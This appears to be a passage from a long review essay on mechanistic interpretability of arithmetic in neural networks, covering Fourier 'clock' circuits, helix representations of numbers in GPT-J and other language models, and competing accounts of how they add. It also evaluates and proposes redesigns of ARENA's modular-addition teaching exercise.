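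### Addition with pictures

The addition pattern reappears most clearly in a very different kind of network, a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained one in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, using handwritten letters from A to W to stand for the numbers 0 to 22. The model received pictures of two letters and had to turn a third, noisy image into the letter for their sum modulo 23. They trained it on 90 percent of the pairs and always kept both orders of a pair in the same set.

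The model grokked when each number always had the same picture. Its attention layer contained waves that depended on a or b alone, at four frequencies (1, 3, 7 and 9). Products such as cos wa sin wb dominated the input to the MLP neurons. The model has no logits, so Kim and colleagues looked for the directions of activity associated with the correct output image. The activity along these directions closely matched the angle-sum identities, including their signs.

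The products appear before the neurons' nonlinear step, so attention must have formed them. This is better evidence of clock-like multiplication than a fit to the neurons' outputs. It also suggests that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' finding that the pure clock does not occur in practice may not hold for every type of transformer. However, Kim and colleagues did not test whether the activity forms a ring or a disc.

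In a harder version, each number had 256 pictures. The model then appeared to work out the sum early in the denoising process and refine the picture later. To find where this switch happened, Kim and colleagues gave the model an image of a wrong answer with varying amounts of noise added. The model could still correct the answer if there was enough noise, but otherwise kept the wrong one. They could predict the switch point well from how strongly the model's internal activity concentrated on a few frequencies (R² = 0.84). They leave open whether diffusion models use similar mechanisms for anything other than modular addition.

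## Do language models add this way?

Language models store numbers partly as positions on circles, as the standard addition network does. But researchers have not shown that the models then add with the clock algorithm, and some find no single algorithm.

The task is also different. The standard network's answers wrap around at 113, whereas a language model asked for 50 + 70 should answer 120. A wave that repeats every ten numbers gives 120 and 20 the same score, so the model also has to work out roughly how large the answer is.

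### Last digits and rough sizes

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found the first evidence that a language model adds with waves. They took GPT-2-XL, a model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights that had already learned to predict text. They trained it further on sums of numbers up to 260 in everyday wording, such as "Put together 15 and 93". It then got 99.74 percent of the held-out sums right.

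Zhou and colleagues checked which answers each layer favoured. Some layers raised the logits of all numbers close to the right answer. Others raised the logits of every number that has the same remainder as the right answer when divided by a small number such as 2 or 10. For 15 + 93, the remainders fix the last digit as 8, so the answer could be 98, 108, 118 and so on. An estimate of the sum that is off by less than 5 is then enough to pick out 108.

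To test this division of labour, they filtered waves out of the layers' outputs. Without the long waves in the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 36 percent, and the wrong answers were often off by 10, 50 or 100. Without the short waves in the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78 percent, and the errors were smaller than 6. Removing the short waves from the MLP layers or the long waves from attention left accuracy at 98 percent or higher. The MLP layers therefore mainly estimate the answer's size, and attention mainly determines its last digit. The split is only partial, because removing the short waves from both kinds of layer lowered accuracy to 27 percent.

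The waves came from GPT-2-XL's earlier training on text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on sums alone, it developed no such waves and reached 94.4 percent accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached only 54 percent when trained on sums alone, but 100 percent with number embeddings from a model trained on text. The standard addition network, by contrast, learns its waves from the sums themselves.

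### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three language models, without further training, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 percent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 percent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 percent. These models have six to eight billion weights and represent every number in this range as a single token.

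In GPT-J, the values that represent a number after the first layer contain waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, along with a part that rises in a straight line. Kantamneni and Tegmark combined these into one formula, in which each internal value is a weighted sum of

a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With one period, this describes a helix, like a spiral staircase. For T = 10, a number's last digit gives its direction around the staircase, and its size gives its height. The full formula has four circles that share one straight line.

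They chose the period of 100 partly because people write numbers in base 10. The peak at period 2 appears in a Fourier transform of 360 numbers but not of 361. The Fourier plots alone are therefore weak evidence, and the case for the helix depends on activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another.

Suppose a researcher runs GPT-J on 12 + 30 and records its values at the token 12, then runs it on 45 + 30 and inserts those values at the token 45. If the values contain what the model uses to add, the logit for 42 should rise. Kantamneni and Tegmark did this with the full recorded values and with simpler approximations of them. The table shows the average rise at the layer where each version worked best.

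| Task | Full values | Helix | Nine principal components |
|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 |
| a mod 2 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 1.00 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.56 | 4.77 |

For addition, the helix restores 86 percent as much as the full values do. It restores more than the principal components do, although those are the directions in which the values vary most, so it better captures what matters for addition. The circles without the straight line restore 6.83, so they carry most of the information. A polynomial with nine terms restores only 3.09.

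Two further checks support the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit any arbitrary data. Removing the helix from GPT-J's values did about as much damage as removing all of the values. But for the last three tasks in the table, the principal components did better than the helix, so GPT-J probably also stores something about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

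Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that circles protect the model from small errors. They tried adding with only a straight line fitted to GPT-J's number representations. The fit was almost perfect (R² = 0.997), but when the answer was below 100, this method was right less than 20 percent of the time, while GPT-J was right more than 80 percent of the time.

### From two helices to a third

GPT-J has 28 layers, numbered from 0. According to Kantamneni and Tegmark, it adds in four steps:

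1. It represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy these helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b.
4. The MLPs in layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into logits for the answer.

GPT-J relies mostly on a small share of its attention heads and neurons to add. Of the 448 attention heads, 20 account for about 84 percent of the heads' combined effect. Eleven carry the inputs, five send the helix for a + b to the logits, and four do some of both. With about one percent of the neurons active and the rest fixed at their average values, GPT-J still completed 80 percent of the test sums. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the preactivations of those neurons with fitted waves, the model kept about three quarters of that performance.

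Kantamneni and Tegmark's main evidence for the clock algorithm is the helix for a + b at the last token. At some layers, patching with the nine-part formula for this helix works better than patching with 27 principal components. But the helix shows only the result of the computation, and they concede that they do not know how the MLPs produce it from the helices for a and b. They suspect that the model uses the angle-sum identities, but they could not isolate that step.

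The pizza algorithm would fit the same evidence, since it also starts with circles for a and b and ends with a circle for a + b. The preactivations of GPT-J's neurons in layers 14 to 18 consist mainly of waves in a or b alone. These neurons resemble the simple neurons that McCracken and colleagues found in small networks, whether attention was constant or learned. "Clock" is therefore a less precise label for GPT-J than for the standard addition network, where at least two attention heads form products.

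The fit is also weaker in Llama3.1-8B, the most accurate of the three models, where the helix for a + b restores less of the answer than in the other two. Kantamneni and Tegmark think this model uses additional methods, and they suspect the reason is its gated MLPs, which multiply two weighted sums of the input. This is surprising, because a gated MLP can form the clock algorithm's products directly, while ReLU neurons cannot.

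GPT-J's mistakes fit a method based on waves. Among its wrong numerical answers, 45.7 percent are ten too low and 27.9 percent are ten too high. The final logits rise and fall with a period of 10, so the model also gives high scores to numbers ten away from the right answer. Errors of minus ten were not more common when the last digits added up to ten or more, which counts against Kantamneni and Tegmark's first suspicion, missed carries. Zhou and colleagues had already seen the same pattern from outputs alone, when every error they counted from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was a multiple of ten.

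### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined some of the same models in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* and reached a different conclusion. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3 on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. For Llama3-8B, their main example, the numbers and answers went up to 1,000.

They first used patching to find the layers and heads that matter, then fixed everything else at its average value. On a scale where 0 means every component is at its average and 1 means the whole model is active, the remaining circuit scored 0.96. It contains few attention heads but most of the MLPs. In the second half of the model, where the answer first appears, about 200 neurons per layer (roughly 1.5 percent) were enough.

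Nikankin and colleagues then plotted each important neuron's activation over a grid of the two inputs, as students do with the standard addition network. Many neurons followed simple rules. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, so it was active for 226 − 68 and slightly raised the logit of the right answer, 158. Others responded when the first number was even, or when the result had a particular remainder. The researchers call the collection a bag of heuristics, because each rule only narrows down the answer and the model adds up the rules' effects on the logits.

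A program compared the inputs that most activated each neuron with the inputs each rule should cover, and counted an overlap of more than 60 percent as a match. It found at least one matching rule for 91 percent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation. That figure depends on the list of rules, which the researchers wrote after looking at the neurons, and a long enough list could match almost any neuron.

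Their ablations are stronger evidence. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on sums covered by that rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95 percent. Accuracy on other sums usually fell less. Switching off neurons from several of the rules that applied to a sum reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons from other rules.

The account explains the model's mistakes less well. Nikankin and colleagues expected Llama3-8B to fail when too few rules applied, but the sums it got wrong had more matching neurons on average than those it got right. The neurons' total support for the right answer was only slightly lower for the sums it got wrong.

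### Two paths in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Single neurons are often hard to interpret, so the researchers trained a substitute for the model's MLPs. The substitute has up to 30 million units, called features, of which about 235 are active at a time on average. Its reconstruction error is about 22 percent, so the researchers checked their findings by changing the original model.

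They found two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to give a sum near 92. The other handles last digits, and contains a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and promotes answers that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95.

Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would give a last digit of 2. The experiments confirm that the paths are separate but do not show exactly how the last-digit path works.

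The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. The model needs entries like this as an intermediate step, because no single unit can detect that a sum is 5 by adding a contribution from a to a contribution from b and becoming active if the total is positive. The unit's totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4, because both pairs contain the same four contributions. A unit that is active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which makes 5.

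When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. A model's description of its own method is therefore poor evidence of how it adds.

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement arises because Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the values that pass between layers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe single neurons. A neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 can use waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10, and one that responds to a range of results can use the wave with a period of 100 or the straight line.

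Both descriptions would also fit the standard addition network. Each of its frequency-14 neurons responds almost equally to numbers 8 apart, so a researcher could list each one as a heuristic. But the output weights combine 44 such neurons into a single wave in a + b, and a list of heuristics would not show this.

The ablations by Nikankin and colleagues do not settle whether GPT-J uses a similar formula. Switching off the neurons that respond to sums ending in 5 should reduce accuracy on those sums in particular, whether they implement separate rules or form the last stage of a wave calculation.

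A better test is how much of the model's behaviour a short formula can reproduce. In the standard addition network, five waves explain 95 percent of the variance in the logits, and removing everything else improves the answers. In GPT-J, fitted waves keep about three quarters of the chosen neurons' performance. The loss could come from imprecision in the fit, or from rules that waves do not describe. Waves do not describe some important features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, such as those for numbers that begin with 95.

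Researchers still disagree about whether language models use one procedure for every sum. Kantamneni and Tegmark claim that all three of their models use the clock algorithm, possibly alongside other methods. Nikankin and colleagues deny that language models use any robust algorithm for arithmetic. The disagreement may be partly due to the choice of model, because Kantamneni and Tegmark worked mainly on GPT-J and Nikankin and colleagues on Llama3-8B. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not test Llama3-8B, but of their three models, the helix for a + b was least effective in its successor, Llama3.1-8B. There is stronger evidence that models combine a rough size with a last digit, since Zhou and colleagues and the Anthropic researchers found this with different methods in different models.

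### Peaks without usable digits

All of this work relies to some extent on Fourier peaks, which can also arise without any useful structure. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including large language models and word embeddings that predate transformers. The peaks appear even in a plain count of how often each number from 0 to 999 occurs in the training text.

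Fu and colleagues therefore also tested whether a simple linear classifier could predict a number's remainder from its embedding. They scored the classifier on a scale from 0 for guessing to 100 for perfect classification. For the last digit, it scored 85 on embeddings from a transformer with 300 million weights. Embeddings from an LSTM, an older type of network, trained on the same text had a larger component at period 10, but the classifier did no better than guessing on them.

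They proved that a number's embedding can contain a strong wave even when the remainder can't be read from it. For example, suppose a network represents each number by its last digit plus three times the number formed by the other digits. The values 0, 1, 2, …, 9, 3, 4, 5, … contain a clear wave with period 10. But 29, 36, 43 and 50 all have the value 15, so the value alone isn't enough to determine the last digit.

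In another experiment, they replaced every number in the training text with one drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared overall. The peaks remained, but the last digits became unreadable. When they instead swapped the numbers between passages, the score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29. A transformer therefore learns usable last digits partly from the words around a number, such as those that distinguish a year from a price.

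Fu and colleagues include Nanda and colleagues among those who inferred modular structure from Fourier peaks. The warning applies to a student who stops at the embedding plot, but it does not undermine the rest of Nanda and colleagues' analysis, which traced the waves through to the logits and tested them by ablation. The classifier test would not apply directly to the standard network, because 113 is prime and the network's waves do not correspond to exact remainders.

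### Long sums, carries and calendars

Many models write a long answer digit by digit from the left, so they need the carry from columns they have not yet written, a problem that single-token sums do not have. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in Qwen3-4B with 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers.

They define a column's carry potential as the total of the column to its right divided by 10, plus the total of the column after that divided by 100, and so on. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. The true carry is the whole-number part, 1, so the hundreds digit is 1 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 6, and the full answer is 651.

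Wen and colleagues propose that the model makes a noisy, continuous estimate of the carry potential and then rounds it down. If the true value is 1.98, a small overestimate turns a carry of 1 into 2, and the digit comes out one too high. As this predicts, errors were common when the carry potential was near a whole number and rare in between. In many cases where the model wrote the wrong digit, small classifiers could recover the right one from its final layer, and Wen and colleagues used this to correct some of the errors.

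These results are compatible with Kantamneni and Tegmark's finding that missed carries do not explain GPT-J's mistakes. GPT-J gave the answer to each two-digit sum as a single token, so it did not have to carry from one written digit to another.

The carry account does not extend to multiplication. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models on 16,991 products and found that, for Qwen3.5-2B, the account predicted errors less well than a constant error rate. When this model got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (odd or even) as the right one 92.7 percent of the time, compared with about 44 percent by chance. This would make sense if the model stores a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself, as a separate wave with period 2 would allow. But the study examined only the models' answers, not their internal workings. The parity effect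 was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent in a Llama and a Gemma model, both of which were much less accurate.

Adding months or days of the week is closer to modular addition, since they wrap around. A model could handle months with a circle of period 12, like a clock face. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama instead uses base-10 addition to reason about such cyclic concepts. A language model may thus reuse its method for ordinary sums even when the quantities wrap around.

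### How the settings differ

| | Standard addition network | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Addition modulo 113 | Predicting text, which sometimes contains sums |
| Inputs | 12,769 questions | Any text |
| Waves | A few frequencies that change with the random seed | Mainly periods 2, 5 and 10 |
| Circuit | Nearly separate groups of neurons, all used for one task | Overlapping parts that also serve other tasks |

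Training on one task makes the standard network easier to interpret, because everything useful in it must help with addition. Language models, however, share components between tasks. Nikankin and colleagues found that only about 45 percent of the neurons important for each arithmetic operation were unique to that operation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 is also active in some journal citations. For volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, the model predicts the publication year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing this feature with the one for 9 and 9 changed the predicted year to 1998. A researcher who tested only written sums would have missed this use.

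Researchers can test a language model on every input if they limit the question. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested all 10,000 two-digit sums, but they used one fixed prompt for each model, and the models did much better when the prompt included more instructions. The patching experiments used only sums that the model got right, so their results describe successful addition in a particular format.

The waves also have different origins. With a prime modulus, no frequency has an advantage over another, so the random starting weights determine which ones a network uses. In language models, the way people write numbers favours certain periods. Fu and colleagues tested this by training transformers on six-digit addition in different bases. In base 10, a classifier could read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15, modulo 3, 5 and 15. These periods match the factors of each base (10 = 2 × 5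 and 15 = 3 × 5), as in the Chinese remainder theorem. The number 16 is not a product of smaller numbers that share no factors, and in base 16 the peaks fell at arbitrary frequencies and the classifiers did no better than chance.

How numbers are split into tokens also matters. Fu and colleagues trained transformers on nine-digit addition with three digits per token. Each token of the answer is then a sum modulo 1,000, apart from the carry, so ordinary addition contains modular addition. These transformers all learned to represent remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in a readable form. When every number and answer fitted into a single token, the sums didn't wrap around, and the waves the transformers learned varied with the random seed and the optimiser. Addition in a language model therefore resembles the standard exercise only when the answer is split into several tokens.

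### Grokking in pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Two of these studies tracked number skills throughout pretraining, and both found that the skills improved gradually instead of jumping late.

Fu and colleagues measured the embeddings of a transformer with 300 million weights as it trained on 10 billion tokens of text. The waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 grew smoothly, and so did the accuracy with which a classifier could read the remainders. Fu and colleagues contrast this smooth growth with the grokking that Nanda and colleagues observed.

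Nikankin and colleagues examined saved copies of Pythia-6.9B from every 10,000 training steps between step 23,000 and step 143,000. The neurons that followed rules in the final model appeared gradually. In each earlier copy, those already in place provided an average of 79 percent of what all the rule-following neurons contributed. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy almost to zero in every copy, so the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier method. But Pythia was already good at arithmetic by step 23,000, so a sudden change could have happened before then.

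The difference may come from how language models are trained. The standard addition network trains on the same few thousand sums over and over, whereas pretraining usually includes most passages only once or a few times, so a language model has less opportunity to memorise them first.

Grokking can reappear when a large transformer trains repeatedly on a small set of sums. Fu and colleagues trained their 300-million-weight transformer from scratch on about 500,000 single-token sums, for roughly 1,000 passes. With the AdamW optimiser, it grokked from one of two random starts and never generalised from the other.

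Neither study rules out grokking in pretraining. A smooth average over many numbers could hide sudden improvements on particular kinds of sum at different times. To detect these, researchers would have to track accuracy separately for sums that did and did not appear in the training text, which neither team did.

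## Does the exercise teach reverse engineering or give a false picture of it?

The exercise gives students good practice in testing an explanation but much less in finding one. It also makes reverse engineering look more conclusive than it usually is, because the account of the standard addition network is nearly complete, while accounts of how language models add are partial and disputed.

### What students practise

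When Nanda published the analysis in 2022, he recommended the problem to newcomers because it is concrete and the networks are small enough to study in a browser notebook. Students can complete a whole investigation of one network, deriving a formula from its weights and then testing that formula. The Fourier transform suits few other networks, but the reason for using it is general. After seeing 128 confusing numbers turn into six waves, a student has good reason to check, for any network, whether its neurons are the right units to look at.

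The causal tests can also teach caution. When Balcells kept only each neuron's key frequency, the loss fell slightly. A higher loss would have shown that the discarded waves mattered, so he concluded only that the result had failed to disprove his hypothesis. He then removed the 79 neurons that fire for nearly every input, and the loss rose sixfold, from 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. He had suspected that whatever lay outside the key frequencies was noise, but these neurons evidently did something useful, although he could not say what.

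Students also recover an algorithm that nobody designed. Nanda did not predict it or do anything to encourage it. This makes the exercise more persuasive than one in which students look for a mechanism the teacher built into the network.

Nanda made a broader case for small networks in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on AI risk, arguing that it is very hard to make progress on a complex system without understanding some part of it that you can build on. Asked whether findings from one-layer transformers would hold for much larger models, he said he was confused about this too and only experiments could settle it. His main evidence was induction heads, attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by finding the last occurrence of the current token and copying what came next. Researchers first found them in two-layer models without MLPs, and then in every transformer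 they examined, up to about 13 billion weights.

That precedent shows that some findings carry over from small models. It is weaker evidence that findings about modular addition will carry over, because text often contains repeated sequences but rarely sums modulo 113.

Pearce and colleagues also say it is not yet clear how to apply these techniques to the largest models. They propose training a simpler model, using it to explain puzzling parts of a larger one, and repeating this as often as necessary. They take one such step in their article, from a network with 20 weights to one with 3,216, about 160 times as many. GPT-J has about 26,000 times as many weights as the standard addition network, so a student who goes straight from that network to GPT-J skips the intermediate steps this approach relies on.

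### What the exercise hands over

*How ARENA course material gets made*, by one of the course's main writers, describes how a research result becomes an exercise. The writer reproduces the core result in a notebook, starting from existing code where possible, then divides the notebook into tasks that each test one key idea. The examples come from other exercises, but the same method applied to modular addition would give students a route with the dead ends already removed, and students could tell from each task which idea to use next.

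This matters because finding a hypothesis is often the hardest part of the work. Stephen Casper argued this in a 2023 series of posts on interpretability from an engineer's point of view. He objected that researchers tend to choose toy tasks whose mechanisms are easy to guess, so success on them is weak evidence about networks whose mechanisms nobody can guess. In the standard exercise, the course gives students the hypothesis, so they check that the network uses waves without having to consider what else it might use.

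Course designers can reasonably reply that beginners might search for weeks without thinking of a Fourier transform. Nanda mentions a friend who came up with the algorithm independently while exploring grokking, so discovering it is possible, but one case doesn't show how most students would do. As a compromise, the course could withhold the transform for an hour or two. Plots of attention and neurons show stripes without any Fourier analysis, and students could propose their own ways of measuring the pattern before seeing the notebook's method.

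The modular addition exercise only partly meets a criterion from the same account, that an exercise should teach general ideas and not the particular features of one network. The account's writer decided against an exercise on causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a network affect an output, partly because the published results on the obvious network to use depended on such features. In a later review of his own work, Nanda likewise described his techniques as very specific to modular addition and not very useful on real models. By this criterion, the exercise is worth keeping for its tests and controls rather than its Fourier code.

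### A clean answer and a perfect score

Nanda has called work on algorithmic tasks "interpretability on easy mode", and his original post lists reasons why the addition network is unusually easy. It performs a single task, and it has far more weights than it needs, so dozens of neurons can do nearly the same job. A language model can always use spare weights to improve its predictions, so it has to use its weights efficiently. Students should therefore not expect a language model's neurons to fall into five clear groups.

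In the later review, he says people often underestimate the jump in difficulty from the addition network to real models, including language models with only one layer. He also thinks people misunderstand grokking. In his view, it is fragile and depends on the right settings and repeated training on the same data, and calling it a key to how language models learn can be misleading. Pearce and colleagues found networks that began to generalise, went back to memorising and then generalised again. A student who sees only the standard loss curve could easily mistake the late drop in test loss for a general law of learning.

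Students also have no natural errors to study, because the standard network gets all 12,769 sums right. Williams and colleagues recommend studying a system's behaviour in unusual cases and looking for patterns in how it breaks down, because different algorithms fail in different ways. Students can produce errors by removing parts of the network, but they don't learn to look for evidence in a model's ordinary mistakes, which they would need to do with other models.

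Students also don't get to decide when an explanation is good enough. Williams and colleagues think that depends on the explanation's purpose, but the notebook already sets the purpose, the way of dividing up the network and the stopping point. The dispute over permutation networks shows how this judgment can go wrong, since two teams each found convincing patterns and mistook them for the whole algorithm.

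Even the standard network is less tidy than the exercise suggests. Nanda trained it for 50,000 epochs but analysed the checkpoint from epoch 40,000, because the network changed around epoch 43,000 in a way he did not understand. The training loss fell a little, the test loss rose, and the network began to attend significantly to the "=" token, which it had previously ignored. He thought the change was not central to explaining grokking, and leaving it out was reasonable for a research project. But students therefore start from a checkpoint chosen partly to avoid behaviour he could not explain.

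### Full understanding or practical use?

The value of the exercise also depends on what interpretability is for. In late 2025, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving away from trying to completely reverse engineer networks. Instead, it would start from practical safety problems, try simple methods first and measure progress on concrete tasks. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied that the more ambitious goal of fully understanding networks was still worth pursuing.

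The modular addition exercise fits Gao's goal more closely. It asks students to account for a network's whole computation, whereas a practical project might only need to detect one behaviour reliably. Nanda had already written in his review that algorithmic work was "largely played out", except for toy networks that capture a property researchers care about in real models. He was judging the value of new research, however, and an old result can still make a good exercise. Under either approach, it matters that students learn to keep a control, try to refute their own explanations and measure what remains unexplained.

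ARENA's curriculum has moved in the practical direction. After its programme in early 2026, ARENA announced new material on pragmatic interpretability, linear probes (simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal values) and attribution graphs (which trace how a model's internal features influence one another and its answer). One participant in the next programme questioned whether the course should still emphasise mechanistic interpretability so much, given the industry's changing priorities. But nine of the 26 participants chose mechanistic interpretability as their favourite part, more than chose any other.

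### What ARENA's surveys measure

ARENA surveys its participants before and after each programme. The table shows their average answers about the week on transformers and interpretability, with confidence rated out of ten.

| | January–February 2026 | May–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 before, 7.0 after | 3.7 before, 6.4 after |
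| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 before, 8.7 after | 4.3 before, 7.9 after |
| Estimated time to learn the same material alone | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

Participants rated the week as a whole, and neither report lists modular addition among the week's topics, so these figures don't measure the exercise itself. They also record confidence rather than skill. ARENA concedes that self-assessment is imperfect, and asked participants afterwards how accurate their first ratings had been. Roughly equal numbers said they had overestimated themselves, underestimated themselves or been about right, though in the May–June programme most thought they had been about right.

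Confidence is a particularly poor measure for this exercise. If the main worry is that a clean result makes students overconfident, a large rise in confidence could be a sign of success or of overconfidence. There was also no comparison group. ARENA selects its participants carefully, and received 571 applications for the May–June programme, so its results may not apply to an ordinary university class.

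The anecdotal evidence is suggestive but limited. Balcells gained a good grasp of the ablations but admitted that he understood part of Nanda's explanation of grokking only superficially. Nanda reports that at least one researcher he mentored entered the field because of the original work. This is evidence that the result attracts people, but it doesn't show that the exercise teaches them to reverse engineer other networks.

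### A study that could answer the question

A useful study would randomly assign students to the standard exercise, a redesigned version, or an equally long exercise on a language model. Every student would then analyse an unfamiliar small network without hints about which tools to use. The networks that Sun and Toneva programmed by hand would suit this test because their algorithms are known for certain.

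Markers who don't know which exercise a student did would score each student on three things: identifying the algorithm, choosing a test that could have proved the explanation wrong, and stating a level of confidence that matched the result. The study should also include a short task on a language model. Before starting it, students would estimate how much of the model's behaviour a simple formula could explain. If those who did the standard exercise gave much higher estimates than the others, and the formula then explained less than they had estimated, that would be direct evidence that the exercise gives a false picture of reverse engineering.

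Such a study would need more people than one ARENA programme has. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between two groups, it would need about 64 students in each group. With 26 participants split into two groups of 13, it would reliably detect only a difference of more than one standard deviation. A test at the start would let researchers adjust for what students already know, and if its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final scores, about half as many students would be enough.

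### Five ways to change the exercise

Some alternatives already exist in part. The table lists five, with the skill that each one adds.

| Change | Skill | Materials | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide the type of attention | Choosing a test that separates two explanations | Recorded values from several networks with p = 59 | New proposal, although puzzles with hidden algorithms exist |
| Supply a wrong explanation | Refuting a plausible account | The standard network and a one-page argument | New proposal |
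| Use several random seeds | Separating general findings from accidents | Published networks and training runs | Partly in use |
| Remove the clean pattern | Reporting a partial or negative result | A network trained on a random table | Suggested elsewhere, with a new task |
| Continue with a language model | Working with errors and incomplete explanations | A small addition network, then GPT-J | New proposal |

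### An unlabelled network

Courses already use puzzles in which students don't know the algorithm in advance. Bau Lab took the idea from ARENA's monthly algorithmic challenges, and in one of its puzzles students work out how a network finds the largest number in a list. According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026), ARENA's interpretability chapter still included its monthly problems in August 2026. In 2023, Casper set a challenge in which a small transformer labelled pairs of numbers by a secret rule, and Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn published a solution within months.

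In a version for modular addition, the teacher could hide whether each network has fixed or learned attention. The teacher would prepare six networks with p = 59, following Zhong and colleagues' setup for their clock and pizza networks. Students would receive the embeddings, preactivations and logits for all 3,481 pairs, but not the code or the attention fractions, which would reveal the answer. They would classify each network and justify the choice. A student who guessed would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting all six right.

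A student who only fits the clock formula to the logits could easily go wrong, since a pizza network can fit it well. Thinking about the design leads to a much better test. With fixed attention and no LayerNorm, each preactivation h is a contribution from a plus a contribution from b. For any two values of each input,

h(a, b) − h(a, b′) − h(a′, b) + h(a′, b′) = 0,

because every contribution appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Learned attention normally breaks this rule, because its fractions change with the inputs. One of the six networks should be a wide one with learned attention that scores like a pizza on the older measures. Students who treat "pizza" and "fixed attention" as the same thing would misclassify it.

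The teacher knows each network's attention type, so this part is easy to mark. Researchers still dispute whether a network with learned attention "uses the clock", so the teacher should mark the student's reasoning on that question rather than the label the student chooses.

### A wrong explanation to refute

ARENA's material already includes one wrong idea for students to reject, that a network changes at random until it happens to reach the general solution. The early rise in the excluded loss counts against this idea, but the code for that part is mostly prewritten, so students mainly see the idea refuted instead of refuting it themselves.

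A new task could give students the more tempting claim that, in the finished network, attention only copies the two numbers in equal shares and ReLU does all the multiplying. The evidence for this looks good because, on average, every head splits its attention almost equally between the inputs, and networks with fixed attention can learn modular addition.

Students would first write down what the claim predicts, then choose a test. They could replace every attention fraction with its average and measure the loss. If the claim is right, the loss should hardly change. A large rise would be evidence against the claim, but it would not prove that attention forms the products that the clock algorithm needs, because the later layers were trained with attention fractions that vary.

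A better test is to examine the neurons' preactivations, which are their values before ReLU. If attention only copied the inputs in equal shares, the preactivations would contain no waves in a + b. Balcells plotted how much of the variance these waves explain during training, and by the end it was roughly 10 to 20 percent both before and after ReLU. The claim is therefore false as stated, although ReLU may still do much of the multiplying. Students can reach this conclusion with code already in the notebook, so this is the easiest of the five changes to make.

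### Several seeds

Students who analyse only one network can't tell which of its features are accidents. Pearce and colleagues let readers switch between training runs and see different frequencies appear, and arena-in-12-weeks recommends repeating the training with several seeds because the jump's timing can vary considerably. For students who don't want to train anything, the five networks that Nanda and colleagues published are better for isolating the effect of the seed than 575-lab's two runs, which also differ in modulus and training share.

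Students learn more from the comparison if they make predictions first. After studying the main network, they would write ten statements about it and estimate the probability that each one holds for the next network. "It uses five key frequencies" is false for all four other networks, while "removing the key frequencies ruins the answers" is true for all of them. The teacher can score each estimate by the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for true and 0 for false. A student who assigns 90 percent to a false statement loses 0.81 points, and one who assigns it 60 percent loses 0.36.

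Even five networks support only modest conclusions. If all five share a property, the true rate of exceptions could still be as high as 45 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level, since 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. Students who do this calculation will see why researchers who compare network designs train hundreds of copies.

### A task without a clean pattern

Nanda suggested modular subtraction as a first independent project. Students have to adapt the algorithm themselves, but the answer is almost as clean as for addition. To practise on a case with no neat answer, they need a task with no underlying rule.

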